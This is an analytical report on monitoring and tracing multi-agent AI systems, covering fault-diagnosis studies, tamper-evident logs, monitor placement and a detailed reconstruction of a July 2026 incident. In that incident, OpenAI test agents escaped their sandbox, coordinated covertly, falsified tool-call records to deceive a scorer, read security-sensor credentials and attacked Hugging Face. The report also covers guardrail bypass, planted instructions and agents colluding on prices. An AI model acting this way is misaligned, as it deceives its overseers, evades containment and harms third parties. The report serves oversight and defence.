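A single monitor can search spans from different frameworks only if the frameworks describe the same operation in the same way. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are meant to provide this common vocabulary. *Beyond Black-Box Benchmarking* (Moshkovich, Mulian and colleagues, March 2025) found that the conventions still mostly covered model calls and lacked full support for agents. In the paper's survey of 38 practitioners, 77% had trouble finding the root causes of failures. By November 2026 the conventions also covered agents. According to *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*, they record each agent invocation, model call and tool call as a span, and token use and duration as metrics.

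A common vocabulary doesn't join the records by itself. In the IT-operations system that the same paper describes, five of the six agents record their model and tool calls with software built on OpenTelemetry, but each writes to its own log. To follow a request, an operator has to join the logs of all the agents it reached. The developers note that sending the trace context over A2A, the protocol their agents use to exchange messages, would let an operator follow the request directly. A2A has reached version 1.0, so a finished protocol doesn't guarantee connected traces. Zhang and colleagues' test systems also use A2A, but their traces include the spans that connect one agent to the next. The gap in the IT-operations system therefore seems to come from how its developers set up the tracing, so an operator has to check each system for it.

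Seyedghorban and colleagues built context propagation into their recording tool. The tool can add the trace context to a message when one agent sends it, restore the context when another agent receives it, and record how the two events are related. It can also delay, drop or shorten messages at the same points. A faulty run and a normal run then have comparable spans, which makes it easier to see where the fault had an effect.

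They tested this by delaying a single step by one second on 30 programming tasks, running each five times. Amplification is the extra running time divided by the delay, so a value of 1 means a one-second delay made the whole run one second longer.

| System | Delayed step | Mean amplification | Median amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and coder | Model call | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Planner and coder | Handoff | 1.30 | 1.39 |
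| ChatDev | Model call | 48.1 | 13.9 |
| ChatDev | Handoff | 59.2 | 6.6 |

In ChatDev, the handoff delay looks worse than the model delay by the mean but better by the median, so a few very slow runs probably dominate the means. Chance may also explain some of the amplification. When Moshkovich and colleagues ran an agent-based calculator five times on each problem, its running time varied by about 45% of the average without any added fault. With that much variation, a job of a few minutes could easily take an extra minute. The results show that the tool can measure delays along a trace, but they are weak evidence about which step is more sensitive.

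### Finding faults in traces

Zhang and colleagues tested how well language models can diagnose a fault from a trace. They inserted ten types of fault into five multi-agent applications, removed any markers of the insertion, and collected 250 faulty traces and 25 clean ones. Each model had to rank the possible fault types and name the affected component. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, ranked the right type first in 24.8% of faulty traces, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It identified the right component in 31% of the traces where the fault had a specific location, and got both right in 22%.

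Its performance varied greatly by type of fault. There were 25 traces of each type:

| Fault | Sign in the trace | Traces with the right type in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Tool returns an error | Error status | 24 |
| Message between agents times out | Timeout error | 23 |
| Tool responds 15 seconds late | Long duration | 11 |
| Task goes to the wrong agent | Unexpected recipient | 10 |
| Tool output altered | Content differs from a normal run | 4 |
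| Same tool call repeated | At least three identical calls | 2 |
| Guardrail bypassed | "Pass" for a request that breaks the rules | 1 |
| Oversized output fills the model's context | Output much longer than normal | 0 |

The model also recognized 22 of the 25 clean traces. Its failure on repeated calls is weak evidence about the limits of tracing, because the trace showed how many identical calls were made and a short program could have counted them. Zhang and colleagues left such rule-based detectors for future work.

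The bypassed guardrail is harder to detect. A guardrail is a check that should block forbidden requests, and a forged "pass" looks exactly like a real one. A monitor can detect the forgery only if it has the rules that forbade the request. None of the five models found more than one of the 25 cases. Adding a normal trace of the same task for comparison helped with other faults. For Qwen3-14B, it raised detection of oversized outputs by 55 percentage points and of slow tools by 35. It did not help with the guardrail, because the normal trace also contained a "pass".

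Shortening the traces to one line per span did not reduce DeepSeek's accuracy, which was 24.8% with the short version and 21.6% with the full text. The cost of reading all 275 traces fell from $16.45 to $1.91.

A monitor can also learn what normal runs look like and flag departures from them. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) trained neural networks on more than 2,000 normal runs of each application. The networks compress and then reconstruct a run's measurements, such as durations, token counts and a numerical summary of the models' text. The monitor raises an alarm when the reconstruction is poor, because this means the run is unlike the training runs. Averaged over seven kinds of failure, three of them involving malicious user input, it detected 77% of faulty runs with a false-alarm rate of 27%. It took 0.06 seconds per decision, while the fastest monitors based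 on language models took more than eight seconds.

| Failure | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted on a web page | 94% | 6% |
| Malicious instructions in the user's input (average of three kinds) | 84% | 24% |
| Biased answer | 65% | 33% |
| Invented facts | 65% | 12% |
| False information planted in a database | 61% | 65% |

The planted web page sent the agent to one misleading address after another, which made its runs unusual. The poisoned database changed what the agents wrote but affected their timing less. For that attack, the combined monitor did worse than guessing, while a version that used only the text detected 71% with 28% false alarms. Solomon and colleagues also had a language model check each alarm, which cut false alarms by about 60% on average. The monitor may need retraining whenever the team replaces a tool, because new normal behavior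 can look like a fault.

### What a trace does not establish

A trace can be complete and accurate without revealing that an operation went wrong. If the tester skips the permission tests and runs the rest, span 10 shows a command that finished without an error. To detect the skipped tests, a monitor needs the list of tests that should have run.

A trace also doesn't show whether an operation was permitted. Span 14 can be traced back through its parents to the planner's order, but the planner may have had no right to give that order. *TRACCIA* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes observability, which describes what happened, from governance, which enforces rules. Traces can support enforcement if someone writes the rules down. Google used Dapper to check whether its programs applied the required authentication and encryption, and whether systems with sensitive data were communicating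 with unauthorized ones. The software team could have a program compare the destination in span 13 with the limit in the user's request.

A trace also does not show that an agent reported the truth. Steinder and Franke (2026) point out in *Towards an Agent Operating System* that conventional services report their status faithfully, while a sufficiently capable agent under pressure may fabricate success or hide evidence of failure. If the tester writes "all tests passed" after two have failed, its message span records the false statement. The span for the test command is better evidence, because a separate program creates it. If an agent can alter that program, the operator needs a record from somewhere else, such as a sensor on the machine.

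The identifiers also don't prove where a request came from. The header has no signature, so a program that can write its own requests can attach another task's trace identifier to them. A monitor should use the request's access key or account to check who sent it.

### Tamper-evident logs and records at both ends

Someone may also change a record after the event. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. With a good function, such as SHA-256, nobody can in practice find a second text with the same fingerprint. The log computes a fingerprint for each new record r from that record and the fingerprint before it:

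hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

If someone changes "public" to "test" in the record of span 13, the fingerprint for that record no longer matches, and neither does any later one, because each depends on the one before. A person who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the program should regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a place that person can't alter, such as another company's server. If it does this every minute, only records from about the last minute can be changed without anyone noticing.

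Naik and colleagues apply this idea to agents. Their commercial platform stores OpenTelemetry traces in a ledger with SHA-256 fingerprints of the content, as evidence of compliance with the European Union's AI Act. Storing a fingerprint instead of the text protects privacy, and an auditor who later obtains the text can check that it matches. The privacy protection is weak for short, predictable messages, because anyone can compute the fingerprints of "approved" and "rejected" and see which one matches.

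A tamper-evident log can't reveal an event that the program left out or a record that was false from the start, as with the logs that Dai and colleagues falsified.

Recording each message at both ends can expose some of these errors. Seyedghorban and colleagues' tool does this, so a monitor can match the two records by the message's identifier and compare their fingerprints:

| Sender's record | Receiver's record | Likely explanation |
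|---|---|---|
| Present | Same fingerprint | The message arrived unchanged |
| Present | Different fingerprint | Something changed the message on the way, or one record is wrong |
| Present | Missing | The message got lost, or the receiver's side did not record it |
| Missing | Present | The sender's side did not record the message, or someone else sent it |

Having records from both the sender and the receiver also helps when their clocks are inaccurate. Dapper's spans contain times from both machines, and since a request can't arrive before it is sent, the sender's times limit when the receiver's events could have happened.

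The comparison is most useful when separate programs write the two records, because a bug in a shared program can put the same error in both. Differing fingerprints show that the texts differ but not how, so at least one side should keep the full message. The tool's short preview may not be enough, because a limit such as "test site only" could come near the end of a long assignment.

Matching fingerprints also can't reveal that an agent weakened an instruction before sending it, as the planner did with the tester's order not to deploy version 43.

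## What each layer saw in the July 2026 OpenAI incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until 20 July. Its staff had noticed related activity as early as May, according to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Each was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without direct internet access, but all could install software through a shared package service. OpenAI ran the test without the filters it uses in its products because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities.

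METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, reconstructs what the agents did. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents whose tasks seemed impossible began leaving each other messages in the package service and used flaws in it to reach the internet. They soon worked out the answers to their tasks, but wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

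### The signals by date

| Date | Layer | Who saw what | What they did not infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Not stated | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | What this meant for keeping agents contained |
| 27 June | Machine and network | A security tool detects a port sweep (a search for network services that respond); responders trace it to an ExploitGym run that is using the package service as a message board and a route into the network | That they needed to stop the run |
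| 4–5 July | Machine and network | Heavy agent activity makes the package service unavailable; after an alert, responders find that someone has gained administrator access | The leaders of the response do not know about the message board or why it matters |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's own monitoring | Hugging Face announces a break-in by autonomous agents | Which model the agents ran on |
| 19 July | Machine and network | A security tool flags unusual identity-related calls linked to the package service; responders trace them to ExploitGym | Any connection with Hugging Face |
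| 20 July | Records of both companies | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored in an outside account; Hugging Face has already replaced two of them | Investigators now make the connection |

All three alerts that led OpenAI's security staff to investigate came from the machine and network layer. OpenAI doesn't explain how the internal team saw the forbidden access in May. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says OpenAI knew then that models were exploiting a flaw, but the technical report says only that one team had seen the access.

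Of the observations that were lost, that one may have mattered most. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI began training the new, highly persistent model behind most of the incident about two weeks later, on 11 June. Agents could still misuse the package service while the model trained, and OpenAI later found that serious unauthorized communication had risen sharply during one of the training runs that contributed to the model.

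The decision of 27 June is hard to judge because OpenAI does not give the responders' reasons. The port sweep may have seemed ordinary because agents in a hacking test are supposed to look for weaknesses, but the responders had also found a message board, which the test did not call for. They apparently missed that agents had gained administrator access to the package service the day before, since OpenAI first mentions evidence of this in its account of 5 July.

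After the outage, OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the flaw it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again early the next day and had a new message board by that afternoon.

On 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the runs. In that time the agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the security tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials, but an agent that had them might be able to interfere with the tool.

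Hugging Face detected the break-in by correlating security alerts that language models had sorted, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company then tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used an open-weight model on its own machines.

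Each company had part of the evidence connecting OpenAI's agents to the break-in. Hugging Face found the host name of OpenAI's package service during its investigation, and OpenAI had transcripts in which its agents discussed attacking Hugging Face. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. If OpenAI had searched its own transcripts that day, it could have found the connection three days sooner.

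### What the agents' records contained

About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Many wrote openly about what they were doing. One reacted to the board with "We've found other agents!", and another acknowledged that the attack was "outside intended scope" before continuing.

A monitor on a single agent could therefore have detected misconduct, but it would have seen only a small part of the operation because the agents specialized. For example, one found the first working Hugging Face credentials, and others used what it had posted.

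There was no official orchestrator to monitor, because OpenAI had not intended these agents to work together. One agent took on much of that role, and METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to it. Its transcript would have revealed many of the group's plans, although other agents coordinated most of the attack on Hugging Face. But an operator would have had to discover the agent's role before choosing to monitor it as an orchestrator.

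The package service contained plenty of evidence. By 20 July, the part that agents used as their main message board held about 20 million files and directories. About 1.2 million of these were messages and pieces of files that agents had sent each other. METR's initial inspection suggested that less than 5% of the rest came from ordinary use. A simple program that counted new entries could probably have raised an alarm without reading any agent's reasoning.

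Events were hard to piece together from these records because the transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it lacked the time and computing power to reconstruct them. METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time, such as in a website's reply. METR checked this method against exact times that OpenAI had retrieved for 20 tool calls.

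METR also had to work out who had written each message. AI models searched the transcripts to find who wrote 100 randomly chosen messages. They identified the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. Distributed tracing would have made both jobs much easier if the package service had stored the writer's identifiers with each entry. Account names would not have been enough, because many agents shared the same credential until early July.

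The choice of transcripts also affected how much METR could see. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, which covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. A later search looked for agents that had used the message board. Adding those transcripts brought in the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. An investigator who finds an unexpected channel between agents should therefore search for every agent that used it, as well as for known signs of harm.

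### Falsified tool calls

METR found false records of tool calls in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or just over 7%. Some showed output the command had not produced, and others showed a command that had not run. Every case METR found was a small, obvious test. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs of attempts to deceive people.

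OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate these records, but none affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. If its monitors read the same transcripts as METR, the two statements appear to conflict, though there are two ways both could be true.

The monitors may read a separate record that the agents did not affect, but OpenAI does not describe one. METR guesses that a model checking for cheating would have used transcripts like the ones METR received.

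Alternatively, OpenAI may mean that no agent changed a log after the program had written it. This is consistent with METR's evidence, which showed many attempts to edit or delete earlier entries but none that succeeded. The logs would then be intact but contain false information, like the falsified harness logs that passed Dai and colleagues' hash check.

The second explanation seems more likely, but neither organization addresses the question. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI had received METR's draft with the new findings a week earlier, so it probably did not overlook them.

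If the second explanation is right, a monitor that relied on the tool results in these transcripts would sometimes have read false ones. The agents' reasoning was better evidence in this case because the agents still openly acknowledged the falsification there. A record of commands from a sensor the agents could not reach would also have helped.

### Would chain-of-thought monitoring have raised the alarm?

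OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI already had such monitoring at the time, but focused it on staff's use of coding agents rather than on training and evaluation.

OpenAI dates the first post on the new message board to 16:01 UTC on 8 July and the first disclosure of data from a Hugging Face server to 04:38 on 11 July, about 60 hours later. A monitor that started with the board's first post could plausibly have raised an alarm a full day before the disclosure, since it would have had about 36 hours to do so.

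The monitor would also have had many chances to flag an agent, because 53 agents posted on the main board within three hours of its first message. If it had an independent 5% chance of flagging each agent, the probability of flagging at least one would have been 1 − 0.95⁵³, or about 93%. The chances would not be independent, because agents that run on the same model tend to reason in similar ways. But these agents were so explicit that a good monitor would probably have flagged far more than 5% of them.

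Hindsight makes the claim harder to assess. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that OpenAI improved its monitor for the retrospective reviews so that it could better find the kinds of behavior that had occurred in the incident. It does not say how much of this tuning is also in the system OpenAI now uses. A monitor tuned to one incident should do well on that incident, but that is little evidence of how well it would do on the next one.

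METR's searches worked better once it knew what to look for. Its first search for deception missed the falsified tool calls. METR found the 96 cases only after noticing some examples and running a search designed for them.

OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate. METR reports that the July tests involved at least tens of thousands of agents. With 20,000 agents, a monitor that wrongly flagged one run in a thousand would produce 20 false alarms, and responders would have to distinguish the real alarm from them.

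The evidence on two other systems depends less on hindsight, because OpenAI already used them in its products. One is a model that reviews risky tool calls before they run. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested, but OpenAI does not say how many runs it tested. The other is the set of filters for dangerous cybersecurity work, which would have flagged the agents' answers as unsafe. But ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so these filters would presumably also flag agents that followed the rules.

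An alarm would probably have paged someone before the break-in, but that person might not have stopped the run. On 27 June, responders already knew about the message board and still let the run continue.

### OpenAI's new monitoring

The changes cover several layers, and some were still in progress when OpenAI published its report:

| Layer | What OpenAI is adding | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
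| Agent | Monitors that read reasoning, tool calls and sequences of actions in training, evaluations and internal coding | In use; OpenAI aims to cover all work in which a model has tools |
| Machine | Sensors that look for unusual behavior and attempts to gain more privileges; decoys that reveal an intruder who touches them | In progress |
| Network | Several independent detectors for attempts to get around restrictions, for data leaving and for unusual volumes of traffic | In progress |

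OpenAI wants its chain-of-thought monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. Under the new rules, responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof, since the responders on 27 June seem to have looked for a reason to stop the run and found none. OpenAI is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page, and on a tool for stopping all evaluations of a given type.

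Independent detectors should help if agents disable or deceive one of them. But if each detector reports separately, staff could again receive several partial warnings about the same activity. OpenAI plans to escalate when it detects unauthorized coordination between runs, but it doesn't describe how a monitor would connect one agent's message to what another agent does with it.

The company also promises to specify which teams must take part in a response and who can pause or restart work. Responsibilities were still changing after the incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the framework being revised had belonged to a preparedness team that OpenAI dissolved in July.

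### Limits of the outside investigation

Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited their examination to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. They did not examine the training runs in May, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, the effectiveness of its safeguards or its response. So no outside investigator has published an assessment of the 27 June decision or tested OpenAI's claim about chain-of-thought monitoring.

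The investigators depended on OpenAI for their data. OpenAI provided more each time they asked, but they could not search its systems directly or question the main model. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and the investigators had a little over 90% of what the agents did on the message board. By the time the investigators retrieved the board's contents, agents had gained the access needed to alter them, although METR thinks significant changes are unlikely.

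Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. Its reports totaled well over a thousand pages. In one case it missed a large amount of data, and in another it invented differences between two datasets. The counts of agents and messages are probably about right because they come from simple searches and large numbers, but the findings about motives and deception are less certain.

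OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also acknowledges that some of its drafting decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators, though it stands by its findings. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) argues that outside evaluators need more time, access that is protected when their conclusions are unwelcome, and permission to examine the company's decisions.

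### Failures of visibility, connection and response

The clearest failure of visibility came during the attack. OpenAI received no alert between 8 July, when the agents reached the internet again, and 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The transcripts and the package service contained the evidence, but no monitor that could alert the security team was examining it. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the monitoring failed to warn the researchers running the tests. The administrator access that agents gained on 26 June also went unnoticed for nine days.

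The response failed on 5 July because its leaders did not know that one team had seen the message board in May and that responders had found it again in June. They treated the outage as a security flaw in one service, repaired it and allowed the tests to resume. Singh points out that each group saw the agents' activity as a different kind of problem. A researcher might see odd model behavior in a transcript, a security tool might detect suspicious network traffic, and an operator might notice a broken service. The three-day delay after Hugging Face's announcement was a similar failure to connect information held by two companies.

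The decision on 27 June was a failure of response. The security tool had raised an alert, and the responders had correctly traced it to agents that were using a message board and moving through the network. That was enough to justify stopping the run without another monitor. The delay on 19 July was also partly a failure of response, because the agents gained administrator access to the cluster after the alert.

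Better chain-of-thought monitoring would mainly address the gap between 8 and 19 July. By then OpenAI had already missed two chances to act on what its staff had seen. Singh recommends that before any restart, a safety team with the power to refuse it should review the findings of both research and security staff. On 7 July, such a review could have combined the observations from May and June with responders' recent discovery of the administrator access.

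## Choosing monitor positions under limits of cost and access

After the July incident, OpenAI added monitors at several layers. A smaller team has to choose which layers to monitor, because every monitor uses computing power and produces alarms that someone has to read. Engineers who place sensors in factories and water networks face the same choice. They list the failures that matter, the possible sensor positions, and what a sensor in each position would detect and cost. Then they look for the combination that detects the most within the budget.

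### A placement for the software team

Suppose the software team can spend eight staff hours a week on monitoring and has estimated how much of its expected damage comes from each of five failures. All the figures are invented.

| Failure | Share of expected damage |
|---|---|
| The planner drops "test site only" | 35% |
| The tester skips the permission tests and reports a pass | 22% |
| The planner turns "do not deploy" into advice | 20% |
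| An agent sends customer data to an outside server | 15% |
| The deployer releases a version that nobody tested | 8% |

For simplicity, each monitor catches every case of the failures beside it.

| Position | Failures it detects | Damage covered | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's transcript | Dropped limit, weakened stop order | 55% | 4 |
| Machine sensor | Skipped tests, data sent outside | 37% | 6 |
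| Tester's transcript | Skipped tests | 22% | 2 |
| Network gateway | Data sent outside | 15% | 2 |
| Test log joined to deployment log | Untested version | 8% | 1 |

The greedy rule is to keep adding whichever position covers the most additional damage per hour. It selects the planner's transcript first, then the tester's transcript, then the joined logs. Together they cover 85% of the damage and use seven of the eight available hours, and no other position fits in the remaining hour. The best choice is the two transcripts and the gateway, which together cover 92% and use all eight hours.

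The machine sensor would add 37 points of coverage if the team had no other monitor, but only 15 once it has the tester's transcript. An objective with such diminishing returns is called submodular. In symbols, if f(A) is the damage that a set of monitors A covers, and B contains everything in A and perhaps more, then for any further monitor s

f(A ∪ {s}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {s}) − f(B)

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that when all positions cost the same and an extra monitor never reduces coverage, the greedy rule achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. Suppose the team can monitor k positions. Adding the best k positions would close the whole gap between the current coverage and the best possible. Because returns diminish, at least one of them would close at least 1/k of the gap by itself, and the greedy rule picks a position at least as good. After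 k picks, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap is left, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%.

The guarantee fails when monitors take different numbers of hours, because one that takes few hours but covers little can use up time that a much better one needs. Choosing whichever covers more, the greedy selection or the best single position, gives a weaker guarantee of about 31%. With only five positions, the team can check every combination.

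Failures between agents can break the rule more seriously. The test log shows version 41 and the deployment log shows version 42, so either log alone covers none of the damage from untested releases. The second log becomes more valuable once the team has the first, so returns increase instead of diminishing. A greedy rule that considered the logs separately would select neither. The table therefore lists them as one position, and an operator has to do the same with any other records that reveal a failure only when combined.

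### Learning which stages to watch

Figures for what each position detects are the hardest to obtain. *AgentSoV* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates them from past runs. It uses Stream of Variation, a method from manufacturing, where an error at one machine affects the parts that later machines receive.

AgentSoV groups the steps of a run into stages, such as searching, coding and answering. For each stage it calculates a few numbers from the agent's output, such as a count of failed tool calls or a numerical summary of the text. It then fits two equations to runs without faults:

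state_k = F_k × state_{k−1} + B_k × input_k + H_k × fault_k + noise

reading_k = C_k × state_k + noise

The subscript k is the stage number. The state of the run is hidden, the input is the information the stage receives, and the reading is what a monitor can observe. The fault term is zero in a normal run. F_k describes how much of an earlier deviation carries over, H_k describes which parts of the state a fault disturbs, and C_k describes which parts of the state show up in the reading.

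In the paper's illustration, the state has separate components for retrieval, reasoning and verification. A retrieval fault of size 1 changes them by 1, 0.3 and 0.2 respectively. One stage later, the deviations are 0.9, 0.45 and 0.32, so most of the retrieval error remains and more of it has spread into the reasoning. A stage that checked the retrieved facts would have an F_k that shrinks the error.

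To choose stages, AgentSoV looks for the set S, with at most b members, that maximizes

log det(Σ I_ℓ + ηI)

The sum runs over the stages in S. The matrix I_ℓ measures how much the reading at stage ℓ reveals about each possible fault, compared with normal variation, and η is a small constant. The determinant tends to be larger when the readings reveal different faults. Suppose there are two possible faults and η is 1. Readings A and B each give 4 units of information about the first fault, and C gives 3 about the second. A and B score log(9 × 1) ≈ 2.2. A and C score log(5 × 4) ≈ 3.0, so the rule selects them, although A and B give more information in total. This score is also submodular, so the greedy guarantee applies to the improvement over having no readings.

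Zhang and colleagues tested how often AgentSoV could find the step that caused a failure:

| Test set | Failed runs | AgentSoV | Best of three GPT-5.5 prompts | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One, an orchestrator with workers | 54 | 39.3% | 31.5% | 13.6% |
| BFCL, a single agent that uses tools | 103 | 37.5% | 16.5% | 11.7% |

In Magentic-One, readings from 10% of the stages, which would be two stages in a 20-stage run, gave the same accuracy as readings from all of them. BFCL needed broader coverage.

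The Magentic-One result is encouraging for anyone with a small budget, but the method is wrong in six cases out of ten, so its accuracy had little room to fall. The result also comes from 54 failures in one system. AgentSoV was used to find the cause of failures that had already happened, so the result doesn't show that two monitors could raise an alarm in time.

Which agent a team stops watching also matters. In Magentic-One, hiding the web-search agent's readings reduced accuracy the most. In AEGIS, a set of runs with planted faults, hiding the readings of either of two agents improved accuracy. A perfect monitor would never do worse with more evidence, so AgentSoV evidently failed to ignore uninformative readings. Real monitors often have this weakness, so a team should test a new monitor together with its existing ones.

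### How false alarms and misses add up

Suppose 100 agents work on a task and a monitor on each has a 1% false-alarm rate. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a run is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If five runs in a thousand are bad, responders must find them among about 630 good runs with alarms. To cut the share of good runs with an alarm to 5%, each monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 2,000. The team could instead respond only when at least two agents raise an alarm, which happens by chance in 26% of runs, but it would then ignore an agent that misbehaves alone.

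Monitors' errors are often correlated. An unusual but harmless task might set off all 100 monitors at once. If the monitors always erred together, only 1% of good runs would have false alarms, but each of those runs would have 100 of them.

With missed detections, shared errors do harm. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of bad cases. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they always miss the same cases, both miss 20%, and the second monitor adds nothing. In general, if each misses a share m and the correlation between their misses is ρ, both miss

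m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two monitors each miss 20% of bad runs, both miss 4% when their misses are independent and 12% when their misses have a correlation of 0.5. The second monitor adds false alarms in either case. If each monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm in a good run, adding a second independent monitor to each of 100 agents raises the share of good runs with at least one false alarm from 63% to 87%.

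Monitors at different layers can still fail together if they read the same record. When SWE-agent's harness left tool calls out of its log, any monitor that used that log would have missed them, whether it was watching the worker or the orchestrator. Monitors also fail together when they lack the same fact. If neither the coder's monitor nor the deployer's receives the user's request, both will miss that the words "test site only" were dropped. Two monitors that run on the same model may accept the same excuse. An intruder may also be able to compromise several sensors with one stolen administrator password.

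A kernel sensor and a transcript monitor tend to catch different attacks. In King and colleagues' tests, the kernel record was far better at revealing secretly copied credentials, while the transcript was better at revealing misleading text. Monitors that miss different attacks can together catch more than they would if their misses were independent.

A team can check whether two monitors tend to miss the same cases by planting 100 bad cases and recording which ones each monitor misses. If each misses 20 and their misses are independent, both should miss about four of the same cases. If they share 15 misses, the team would do better to replace one of them with a monitor that reads a different record.

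### Gates and later review

A gate delays every action it checks. If the coder makes 300 tool calls and each check takes two seconds, the job takes ten minutes longer. A review after the run causes no delay and can use the whole transcript, but it can't prevent an action that has already taken effect.

A gate is worthwhile for a given kind of action if

p × d × L > c + f × b

where p is the probability that the action is bad, d is the gate's detection rate, L is the loss that a later review could not undo, c is the cost of the delay, f is the false-alarm rate and b is the cost of wrongly blocking an action. Suppose one public release in a thousand is a mistake, the gate catches 80% of mistakes, and a mistake does $50,000 of permanent damage. The gate then saves $40 per release on average, which is easily worth a delay and an occasional false block that together cost $1. Saving a file is different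 because the file store keeps old versions. If the permanent damage is only $5, the gate saves less than half a cent each time, and a later review is the better choice.

The team can also delay an action's effect without making the agent wait. For purchases between organizations, Reid and colleagues recommend a clearance period in which a person can cancel the deal before it becomes final. Similarly, the deployment tool could accept a public release but wait 30 minutes before carrying it out. This helps only if somebody looks at the release in that time.

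### When the agents belong to several organizations

Suppose the software team rents its tester from another company, which runs the tester on its own machines. The team loses the tester's transcript and the test log, and its machine sensor no longer records the test commands. The best remaining choice is to monitor the planner's transcript and the gateway, which covers 70% of the damage and takes six hours. Spending more hours on the positions in the table would not raise that coverage, because the evidence of skipped tests and untested versions is at the other company. The team could rerun some of the tests itself or ask for a contract that gives it access to the records.

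In their August 2026 framework, Reid and colleagues call this problem a broken attribution chain. Each organization can log its own agents thoroughly, but nobody can join the logs across the boundary. They propose that each participant sign the record of what its agents did, that all participants use a shared identity system linking every agent to a responsible organization, and that the shared log reveal any tampering. If the company had signed a record of permission tests that the rented tester never ran, it could not later deny having made the claim, although the signature would not prove whether the tests had run.

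The framework gives a hypothetical example of a failure that better logs on one side might not prevent. A company authorizes its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then realizes it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start of a negotiation that took several days, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The seller sees an ordinary purchase. The evidence is in the buyer's permission system, and by the time anyone compares it with the deal, the seller may have shipped the goods. The remedy is for the buyer's agent to confirm its authority again before it commits.

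Some failures are visible only to whoever runs the shared environment. Reid and colleagues describe sellers' agents in an online marketplace that each learn, without exchanging any messages, that price cuts don't pay, so prices settle above the competitive level. Each seller can read its own agent's reasoning, but only the marketplace can see everyone's prices move together. The sellers also have the least incentive to report the problem, because they profit from the high prices. The framework therefore suggests that the marketplace's rules require sellers to share their monitoring data, and that the marketplace watch for matching price changes.

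Planted instructions can spread similarly. The framework cites a risk assessment that documented 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. An organization whose agent follows one of these instructions might notice only a single unexpected call to an outside service. If participants had to report incidents to each other, they could connect such observations. OpenAI and Hugging Face took several days to connect theirs in July.

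Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, a March analysis, describe how views can become fragmented even when every participant records its part. In one scenario, a person approves one agent's harmless-sounding goal on a screen that doesn't show a second agent calling a payment service and a third changing a financial database. In another, one agent's display lists three tools and another's lists four, but no display shows the whole sequence of eleven. (The paper does not explain where the other four come from.)

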